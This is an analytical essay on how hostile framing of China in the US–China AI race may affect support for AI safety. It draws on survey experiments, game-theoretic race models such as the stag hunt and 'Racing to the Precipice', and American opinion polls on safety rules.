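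Other rivals offer a way to compare the two explanations. Americans called the Soviet Union an evil empire and feared that it was ahead in missiles, so a rival does not have to be Asian to be described this way. But the case of Japan suggests that prejudice also matters. In the 1980s many Americans talked about Japanese exports as an invasion, even though Japan was a democracy and an ally. They talked this way much less about West Germany, which also sold them a great many cars. Japan's exports were growing faster, however, so prejudice need not explain the whole difference.

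CSET's findings only partly fit the first explanation. Outside the United States, the people who used the competition frame to motivate their audience came most often from the French and Russian governments, and much of the American coverage was about companies such as Google. So the frame itself doesn't seem to depend on fear of Asia. McInerney could reply that an arms race with China still brings to mind images and assumptions that a contest between Google and Amazon doesn't.

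A survey experiment could test McInerney's explanation. Researchers would describe the same AI programme, with the same budget and military uses, but tell some respondents it was Chinese and others it was Russian. They would need to choose the countries carefully, because Americans have political reasons to fear both. If people found the Chinese programme more threatening even when they thought the two governments equally hostile, the result would support the explanation.

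Both views can be true, since competition between the countries may be real even if some descriptions of it are prejudiced. A journalist can avoid the prejudice without losing accuracy. "The Chinese government has restricted exports" and "Alibaba has released a model" are more precise than "the Chinese are coming for our technology". The last phrasing also encourages suspicion of Chinese-American engineers, who may be working for the American side of the supposed race.

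Competition isn't necessarily a race, because a race has a finishing line and two countries can compete over weapons and customers for decades without either one winning. Many people in Washington think the finishing line is AGI. But China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop AGI, and Beijing has made no concerted move to pool its computing power for a single project, as Transformer reports.

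### A test of three messages

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports an experiment in the 2018 GovAI survey that tested whether messages about an arms race change opinions. All 2,000 respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more, and the rest also read one of three short texts.

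The nationalist text said some military and technology leaders wanted much more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The text on arms-race risk warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they couldn't control, which could cause a catastrophe involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's opinion that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity" text gave the same warning but ended with physicist Stephen Hawking's statement that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or could be used for the good of the world.

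Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages. The table shows the answers on military investment. The average scores were calculated from the published responses, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The last column gives the correlation between the answers to the two statements.

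| Text | Agreed with investing more | Disagreed | Average score | Correlation with support for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| Arms-race risk | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | −0.01 |

Across all four groups, support for more military AI was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperating with China (−0.05). Some respondents may tend to agree with whatever they read, which would hide a conflict between the two answers. But many people probably do want both, as they might want a strong army and a peace treaty.

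Only the text on arms-race risk had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe say that it reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", which appears to be the proportional fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45. The share who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by 6 points.

That proportion depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the researchers had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from about 3.61 to 3.45, or by 5%. The drop is clearer when expressed as about a sixth of a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). The summary of the same report has a better description of the result, which is that the text "slightly decreases" support.

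Even this small effect may be partly due to chance. The three texts and two statements gave six comparisons. If none of the texts had any effect, six independent tests would still show at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time. The standard error, roughly calculated from the published tables, is about 0.07 points, so the result would pass the usual statistical test but not a strict correction for six comparisons. It is also odd that the common humanity text had no effect, since its warning about the arms race was word for word the same. Musk's remark may have mattered because he linked the competition itself to war.

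The risk text reduced support for racing but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. About 50% of those who read it agreed with cooperating, compared with 49% of those who read no text. Some readers may have concluded that an arms race is dangerous and that China can't be trusted to end one.

The nationalist text's failure is weaker evidence that race language doesn't work than it seems, because everyone in the experiment, including those who got no text, had just read that an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding a nationalist argument to race language, not the effect of race language itself. Respondents may also have heard the nationalist argument so often that reading it again made no difference.

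### When a politician changes his mind

Insults may change a rival's image more than arguments do. Ghosn and Bayram tested dehumanising language in an experiment in late 2018, with Iran as the adversary. Participants read about a fictional senator who had opposed working with Iran but now supported doing so to defeat Islamic State. In one version, he had earlier said that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. In the other, he had called Iran's rulers an "apocalyptic cult" and compared any agreement with them to one with the devil.

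When the senator was a Republican, average support for cooperation was 2.85 on a four-point scale without the insult and 2.45 with it. The difference is about half a standard deviation, roughly three times the effect of the arms-race text. The estimated chance that a participant would strongly support cooperation fell from 20% to 9%.

The insult did less damage when the senator was a Democrat. Ghosn and Bayram compare a Democrat who used it with a Republican who did not, which mixes the effect of the insult with that of the party. Their published coefficients imply that the difference between a Democratic senator who used the insult and one who did not is about a third as large as for Republicans, and not clearly different from zero. People may take a Republican's insult more seriously because they expect his party to know about enemies. The insult may also make his later change of mind look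 less sincere.

If the result applies to AI, a senator who calls China evil while arguing for chip restrictions could later find it harder to win support for joint safety testing. But the insulting version also claimed that Iran was determined to take over the Middle East, and people may have responded to that claim rather than to the dehumanising words. If so, a senator who said without insults that China planned to use AI to dominate Asia might have much the same effect.

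The experiment also does not show that politicians are stuck with what they have said. Across all versions, about 64% of participants supported working with Iran. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later signed a missile treaty with it. Unlike the fictional senator, who had one paragraph, he had years of meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev to explain the change.

### Frames for AI in general

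Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested two frames unrelated to China. In March 2020 they asked 1,936 American adults about developing, funding and banning AI. Before answering, one group read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and a second read that it could disrupt lives and end humanity. A third group read both statements, and a fourth read neither.

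On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55% of the time. Neither group differed clearly from people who had read no such sentence.

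The pictures that some participants also saw had no clear effect alone, but they strengthened the effect of a sentence with the same message. Support was 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Alexa and Siri, and 2.22 among those who saw the frightening sentence with images of killer machines from films. A television report that combines talk of an arms race with pictures of marching soldiers may likewise have more effect than a newspaper paragraph, although the experiment did not test this.

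Bingaman and colleagues did not ask people what they thought of other countries or whether they wanted their own to develop AI faster. Someone might become more frightened of AI without becoming more hostile to China, or might decide that AI's dangers make an agreement with China more urgent.

In the arms-race experiment, Zhang and Dafoe tested whether the texts changed opinions on policy towards China, but not whether they changed respondents' image of the country. Other parts of the survey asked about the quality of Chinese AI research and the chances of cooperation, but the researchers did not report those answers separately for each text. If a text makes people want less military AI, the experiment therefore can't show whether they changed their minds about China or only became more afraid of accidents.

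### Repetition and competing messages

All three experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a few sentences. A small effect could still matter if it lasts. Suppose one article lowers a reader's support for cooperation by 0.17 points, and the reader sees one such article a week. If the effects add up and each halves every two weeks, support will settle nearly 0.6 points below where it began, as measured just after each article. If each effect halves every two days, support will settle about 0.19 points below, hardly more than after a single article. The three experiments don't show which rate is closer to the truth. The effects may also fail to add up, since a reader who has seen nine articles about an arms race learns little from a tenth.

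The effects of longer messages might last longer. Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing opinion articles and videos, and cite research in which newspaper opinion pieces had long-lasting effects.

People also encounter competing messages. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people who read both the hopeful and the frightening sentence scored 2.55 on average, close to the 2.50 of people who read neither. The two sentences may have cancelled each other out, but their separate effects were too small for the researchers to establish this. Outside an experiment, people choose what to read, so few will see both kinds of message equally. Somebody who already fears China, for example, may click on every article about its new models and skip the ones about joint research.

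A useful experiment would send people real news articles for several weeks. Some would get articles that describe Chinese AI development as part of a race, and others would get equally accurate articles about the same events without that language. Researchers would ask both groups about China's strength, its motives and the need to hurry, then ask again a month after the articles stopped. They could repeat the experiment in China, where people may respond differently because they know the government controls the press.

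### Messages for officials

Companies that talk about a race may be speaking less to the public than to a few hundred people in Washington. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is one insider's impression, and plenty of bills that mention China fail. But if she is even partly right, race language could affect policy without changing voters' minds. Officials who misjudge public opinion might also take headlines about an arms race as a sign of what voters want.

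Officials in the rival country also hear this political speech. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. The line was written to please American voters and companies, but it also gave Chinese officials who disliked such rules an argument against them. The participant's complaint is second-hand, and those officials may have had other reasons for opposing the rules.

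## By what steps could a hostile image lead to less safety work?

An American official can dislike the Chinese government intensely and still want slow, careful testing of AI. His hostility reduces safety work only if it changes a belief that his decision depends on, such as how likely China is to be careful, how bad a Chinese victory would be, or how close China is to winning. Simple models of AI races show how each belief would affect safety work, but not whether real officials or companies reason this way.

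### A choice between care and haste

Suppose we and a rival country each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to rush. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to us. The rival faces the same choice from its side.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 3 | 0 |
| We rush | 2 | 1 |

This is the stag hunt again with every payoff one point lower, so care is still the better choice when *p*, the chance that the rival is careful, is above one half. An official who puts that chance at 40% will rush, because he expects 1.4 points from rushing and 1.2 from care. If good evidence raises his estimate to 60%, he expects 1.6 from rushing and 1.8 from care, so he will choose care.

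If he thinks the first country to build powerful AI will dominate the world economy, the payoff from rushing alone might rise from 2 to 4. Rushing would then bring an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. That is always one point more than the 3*p* from care, so he should rush even if he is certain the rival will be careful. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

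Reassurance about the rival's intentions can therefore prevent a race in the stag hunt, but it is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because a government that expects its rival to be careful can win by rushing.

An agreement could still help if it made cheating less rewarding. If inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a country that rushes, early enough for the other country to rush too, then rushing against a careful rival brings 4(1 − *d*) + 1*d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average. This is less than the 3 a country gets when both are careful if inspectors catch more than a third of cheats in time. The game then becomes a stag hunt, and reassurance matters again.

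If rushing alone is worth 2.5, care is the better choice only when *p* is above 67%. If it is worth 2.9, *p* must be above 91%. If it is worth more than 3, care is never the better choice, no matter how much trust there is.

### Which game is the AI race?

People with a hostile image of a rival think losing to it would be worse. Whether this turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma depends on what happens if both countries hold back.

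In the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, holding back means that nobody builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. A country that rushes while its rival has stopped will either win the race or lose control of its AI. If winning has a benefit of *W* and losing control does harm of *D*, rushing is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10%. At any higher risk, the race is a stag hunt, in which each country does best to stop if the other stops. The formula leaves out the harm from losing to the rival, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But fear of losing still increases how much a country must trust its rival before it will stop.

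Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, assume instead that one of two countries will develop AGI even if both are careful. A careful country then has a 50% chance of coming second. If it accelerates while its rival is careful, its chance of coming first rises to 1 − *x*, but both countries bear a cost *c* from the added risk. With *A* as the value of coming first and *B* as the value of coming second, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

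(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose two careful countries each value coming first at 10 and coming second at 6, and accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. The gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 4, or 1. If the added risk amounts to a loss of 1.5, neither country has a reason to accelerate. Now suppose officials in both countries come to see the rival as an enemy and decide that coming second would be worth only 2. The gain rises to 0.25 × 8, or 2, so both countries accelerate, even though neither has changed its estimate of how careful the rival is.

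A hostile image is therefore a greater threat to careful development than to a complete halt, at least in these two models. This is unfortunate because many proposed safety measures, such as testing before release, would let both countries keep developing AI.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assume that one country can win after both have paused for safety. If the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that a mutual pause can be stable once the harm from losing control of AI is about 0.76 times the benefit of a safe win, for two equally capable countries that are moderately uncertain whether superintelligence is possible. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the figure falls to about 0.23. The winner's advantage in their model partly reflects hostility, so officials who hate their rival need to be much more afraid of AI before a pause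 makes sense to them.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of AI, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. However, a government gives up far less by creating an institute than by accepting a pause, so the institutes are weak evidence of whether governments would accept one. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

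Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a US race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, a race would increase the danger of great-power war and of loss of control, and each country would do better to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

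A formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) leads to the opposite conclusion. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient". The formula leaves out accidents, so a country that pauses alone loses security even if the coefficient is zero. It may describe officials who think of defeat as immediate and accidents as remote, but it doesn't show that they are right.

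Fear of defeat can sometimes favour an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than have AI destroy everyone. That preference can make breaking an agreement more tempting, because losing the race would then be less terrible. By the same reasoning, a government that thinks defeat would be as bad as extinction has more to gain from an agreement that prevents the race.

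### "Racing to the Precipice"

Governments and companies can also choose something between full care and none. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how much safety to give up:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
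4. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to the position of AI researchers who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to the smaller of μ/(2*e*) and 1.

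To see why, suppose range and enmity are both 1 and both teams have chosen a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.8 more to it than a loss, so it gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now one point higher, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts, and its rival does the same. The gain shrinks as safety falls, and at 0.5 the two effects cancel out. Both teams stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster.

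With an enmity of 0.5, when both teams are completely safe, the gain from cutting safety just equals the loss, so neither team cuts it. A rise in enmity from 0.2 to 0.4 would therefore change nothing, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase the chance of disaster from about 17% to 38%. None of these figures is a forecast, since nobody has measured real AI projects on these scales.

Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but one team may be more hostile than the other. If one has an enmity of 1, the other has 0.5, and both know it, the same reasoning leads to safety levels of about 0.68 and 0.78, and the chance of disaster is about 28%. The less hostile team would choose complete safety against a team like itself, but here it accepts some risk because it would otherwise lose too often to a careless rival.

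The gap between rivals also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technologies. In the model, a country that is behind waits to catch up before deploying if its rivals are only moderately hostile or if that country is not very capable.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity depends on how much power the technology brings, as well as on dislike of the rival. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. But even bitter rivals would probably not give up much safety for a slightly better fighter jet. An article that exaggerates the military value of AI could therefore raise enmity without changing anyone's opinion of China.

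### When it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| Range of capability | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
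| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take fewer precautions to make up for it. When both capabilities are known, safety depends on the size of the lead. Suppose enmity is 1 and one team leads by 0.2. It can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, since at any higher level its rival could overtake it by dropping almost all precautions. With a lead of 0.6, it could maintain a level of 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which knowledge does harm. It suggests that accurate news of a close race between American and Chinese laboratories could be more dangerous than no news.

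In their model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If the two teams' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first team wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a team a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 73% chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one in "Racing to the Precipice".

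More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then raises a team's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy is safer. In an example with a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both teams' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6, and safer below that. If luck matters a lot, close rivals gain little from cutting corners and soon stop, but under secrecy, teams that fear they are behind keep taking risks for longer. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s, in which American officials thought they were far behind.

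They therefore dispute only part of the earlier result. They agree that teams are at least as safe when none knows any team's capability, including its own, as when each knows only its own. But they show that also revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce risk, even between bitter enemies.

Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is, so beliefs about it matter. A government that expects the next model to decide the race has more reason to cut corners on safety than one that expects many more years of trial and error. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could, if wrong, make a race more dangerous.

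*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason for openness. In its model, two companies can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster is possible only when the best AI gets ahead of that research. The companies race when the risk is low, and they can keep AI development to the pace of safety research when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

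Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this middle range. A company that hides its newest model can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from abandoning restraint. Armstrong and colleagues couldn't find this effect because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

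Rivalry can even make restraint easier in their model. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If the rival's progress instead lowers profits at a rate of 1.5, the companies can sustain restraint at half the previous level of risk, because they now gain less by racing together. Rivalry here means damage to profits rather than hatred, but the example shows that the harm rivals do to each other can give them a reason to slow down.

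### Strength and intentions

The warning about information hazards applies to knowledge of capability. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team already knows how hostile the other is, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues in their main model. Their results therefore give no reason to avoid learning what a rival intends.

For example, an American official who learns that a Chinese laboratory is only three weeks behind has learned about its capability, and may hurry. If he learns that the laboratory delayed a model because it failed a safety test, he has some evidence about its intentions. His estimate of *p* should rise, and in a stag hunt he may become more careful.

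In practice, it is hard to learn about a laboratory's safety work without also learning about its capabilities. An inspector who checks whether a laboratory has tested its model may also find out how good the model is. Armstrong and colleagues recognise the opposite problem, that keeping capabilities secret can get in the way of trust. Inspectors could partly avoid both problems by confirming that the tests took place without revealing the scores.

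A rival's attitude to accidents also matters. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do and therefore take fewer precautions. In the model, a democracy facing an autocracy then becomes less careful too. The assumption draws on research about military casualties and may not hold for AI, since a disaster that affects everyone would also threaten the Chinese Communist Party. But an American official who believes the assumption could put speed ahead of safety even without thinking that China has aggressive plans.

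### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Most of these models depend on the assumption that safety measures slow development. If a measure takes no extra time or money, even a government desperate to beat China has no reason to drop it. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the assumption explicit by having developers who act safely pay an extra cost and move more slowly. The assumption is reasonable for a long series of tests, but less so for work that makes a model more reliable and therefore easier to sell. Abraham and colleagues also note that haste could cause minor accidents, and that the public reaction could then slow development.

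Haste can also reduce safety even if developers run every safety test. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. They would then make less progress on safety by the time a given level of capability arrives. More safety researchers could make up for some of the lost time, but a government in a hurry might prefer to have them work on capabilities.

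Another common assumption is that the winner takes all. If the loser can copy the winner's discoveries, or sell a cheaper version a few months later, coming second is not so bad and enmity has less effect. But the loser may also go on to build a dangerous system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level affect the chance of disaster, both sides became less careful, because each got less of the benefit of its own precautions.

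The models of two countries also treat each state as a single decision-maker, though *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. In "Racing to the Precipice", with a range of 1, an enmity of 1 and no information, five teams choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%, compared with 50% for two teams. If some of the five are American companies that mainly fear each other, a more accurate image of China would do little to slow them down. Roussel and colleagues add that politicians also compete at home. A president might gain votes by looking tough on China even if a pause would be better for the country.

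Finally, many people assume that no agreement would hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be "extremely unstable" because a country could break out of it too easily. He may be right if nobody can detect a secret project in time. But some agreements don't need outside enforcement. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each country keeps its promise because it gains by doing so. However, officials who see the other country as an enemy might refuse to share anything with it.

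How soon officials expect AGI also matters. Abraham and colleagues consider a version of their game with many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. In the case above, officials see the rival as an enemy, and accelerating against a careful rival is worth 0.5 more than care. If the chance of AGI is 10% in each round, a country that has to pick one policy and stick to it will stay careful as long as care is worth about 0.06 more than acceleration in each round before AGI arrives, for instance because customers prefer safer products. If the chance is 50%, care has to be worth 0.5 more. An official who thinks AGI is a year or two away therefore needs a much better reason to be careful than one who expects it in a decade, even if they have the same image of China.

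## Does fear of a rival weaken public support for AI safety rules?

American polls only partly support the stag hunt's prediction that a hostile image of China should make safety rules less popular. In the stag hunt, a person who expects the rival to rush does better by rushing too. Most Americans favour the rules even when a pollster warns that China could benefit. But in one poll, support for limiting AI development fell from 66% to 50% after the pollsters raised the threat from China.

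Most polls measure only how popular AI safety rules are. To learn whether fear of China weakens support for them, researchers have to vary that fear, or at least whether people are reminded of China, and see whether their answers change.

### Careful or first?

The AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit that argues for more cautious AI development, polled 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. According to TIME, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to make the United States the first country with extremely powerful AI.

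The careful approach included preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone could choose it because they were very afraid of China. The 75% includes both people who would put safety ahead of beating China and people who see safety rules as a defence against China.

The institute also asked a question that named China. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and strict testing. Another 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The cautious option had less support than in the question about going first, but the mention of China may not be the reason. This time it involved policing every other country's AI, which some cautious voters may have thought impossible or undesirable.

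In its April 2026 survey, Change Research, a polling company that often works for Democratic candidates, told voters more plainly that stricter safety rules could threaten the American lead, and most still chose stricter rules. Swartz reports that Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats and independents, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. The company had found similar support in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally.

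These answers are better evidence for the popularity of safety rules than the AI Policy Institute's, because respondents chose the rules despite a warning. However, some may not have believed the warning. A voter who thinks testing costs American companies almost nothing can choose stricter rules without giving up anything he cares about.

A choice between two options also doesn't show how much of the lead people would give up. A voter might accept a rule that shortened an eight-month US lead by three months but reject one that eliminated it. Pollsters could test this by asking different respondents about delays of different lengths.

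### When pollsters raise the Chinese threat

America's New Majority Project, a polling project of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked Americans about the same policies twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible, so the lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17.

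The project's published summary is undated. It discusses the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a possible basis for future laws, so the poll probably took place before Trump returned to office and before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

The 16-point drop is large, but hearing about China may not account for all of it. The summary doesn't mention a control group that answered twice without hearing about China in between. When a pollster describes a threat and then repeats a question, respondents may guess that he expects a new answer. The drop could also understate the effect, since people like to seem consistent and some may have kept their first answer even though the threat worried them.

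Random assignment would solve this problem. Suppose pollsters randomly assigned people to read about either Chinese AI or road building, and asked everyone about limits on AI before and after. If support fell by 16 points among those who read about Chinese AI and by 5 among the others, the text about China would account for about 11 points of the drop, since random assignment should make the two groups alike in other respects.

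Even this experiment would not isolate the effect of fear. A text about Chinese AI may frighten readers, but it may also suggest to them that American limits would help China. That belief could change their answers even if they felt no more threatened than before. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a group that reads about the same Chinese threat and is told that American limits would not change it.

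Surveys already mentioned give some idea of what such a test might find. In Gallup's 2025 survey, support for autonomous weapons was 14 points higher when respondents supposed that other countries had developed them first. Support for fast development rose by the same amount in the Gingrich project's poll. GovAI's nationalist message had no clear effect in 2018, but everyone in that experiment had already read about an arms race. The first mention of a rival may change many answers, after which further arguments may change few.

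### How the wording helps each side

The Gingrich project also asked whether American safety was at greater risk from the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI than from rapid AI development in the United States. Overall, 43% agreed. The share was 47% among Republicans, 37% among Democrats and only 23% among Generation Z, the youngest adults.

This question compares something that sounds like a defeat with something that might turn out well. It also names the Communist Party, which many Americans dislike more than they dislike China. A pollster who wanted the opposite result could ask whether it is riskier for an American company to lose control of a powerful AI system or for Chinese companies to sell more AI than American ones. Both pollsters could say they had compared the danger of AI with the danger of China.

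The table compares the choices that the pollsters offered, in simplified form.

| Poll | In favour of caution | In favour of speed | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, on being first | Keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and adversaries | Being the first country with extremely powerful AI | Helps caution, which also promises protection from enemies |
| AI Policy Institute, on China | Using the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI | Gaining a decisive advantage over Beijing | Helps caution by implying that America could stop everyone else |
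| Change Research | Stricter rules | Keeping the American lead over China | Helps speed by naming a cost of the rules, though only a possible one |
| America's New Majority Project, after raising the threat | Limits on AI development in the United States | Letting Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | Helps speed, since respondents have just thought about a Chinese victory |

The AI Policy Institute and the Gingrich project each used survey wording that suited their own side. The institute wants more cautious development, and the project warned that limits might let China take the lead. Yet the institute found that only half of voters supported its cautious policy when it named China, and the project found that limits remained more popular than speed even after it had raised the threat. Because these results are awkward for the sponsors that published them, they are more persuasive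 than results that favored them would have been.

### Faster than China, but slower than now

News organisations have less obvious reasons to want a particular answer. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, 2026. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Yet Americans also wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

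These wishes can be compatible, because the first is about speed relative to China and the second is about speed relative to today. Suppose American AI improves by 10 points a year on some scale and Chinese AI by 6. The United States could slow to 8 and still be faster. If Chinese AI instead improves by 9 points a year, the United States has little room to slow down unless China does too.

Someone who wants both safety rules and an American lead could favour an agreement with China, or some way of slowing China down without its consent. Many Americans like the second approach. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, a majority supported slowing Chinese AI development as well as keeping the American lead. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Export restrictions are consistent with safety rules at home, but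 if they frighten the Chinese government, it may speed up its own AI development.

More than a third of Americans see China as the leader in AI (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). For them, wanting the United States to lead is harder to combine with wanting American companies to slow down, because the United States could then overtake China only if China slowed down even more.

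People may also have different uses of AI in mind. CBS News found that people hoped for medical and scientific discoveries, but that worry about jobs was widespread. A nurse might want American laboratories to develop a cancer drug before Chinese ones do, and also want hospitals to introduce AI slowly.

Or perhaps few people hold both wishes. If 55% of people want to be faster than China and 55% want to slow down, as few as 10% might want both. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 suggests that the overlap is larger, at least for similar goals. About eight in ten Americans stressed human control and slightly under half stressed competing with China, so at least about a quarter must have stressed both.

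Respondents can call every goal important, so these ratings do not show what they would give up. Change Research's question is more useful because it made voters choose, and most chose safety. Many Americans, then, probably want to lead safely, and would put safety first if they couldn't have both. Some respondents may not have noticed a conflict between the two.

### Is the party gap about China?

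In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast.

Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to stress competition with countries such as China, but similar shares of the two parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. These results therefore don't show that worry about China makes Republicans more tolerant of fast AI development.

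Loyalty to Trump may explain part of the gap between the parties over the speed of AI development. He opposes slowing AI down, so a Republican who says development is too fast is implicitly criticising him. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, the AI Policy Institute found no party gap when it asked about a careful approach. The questions differ too much to show that a gap has opened since then, but the results are a reason not to treat party as a measure of fear of China.

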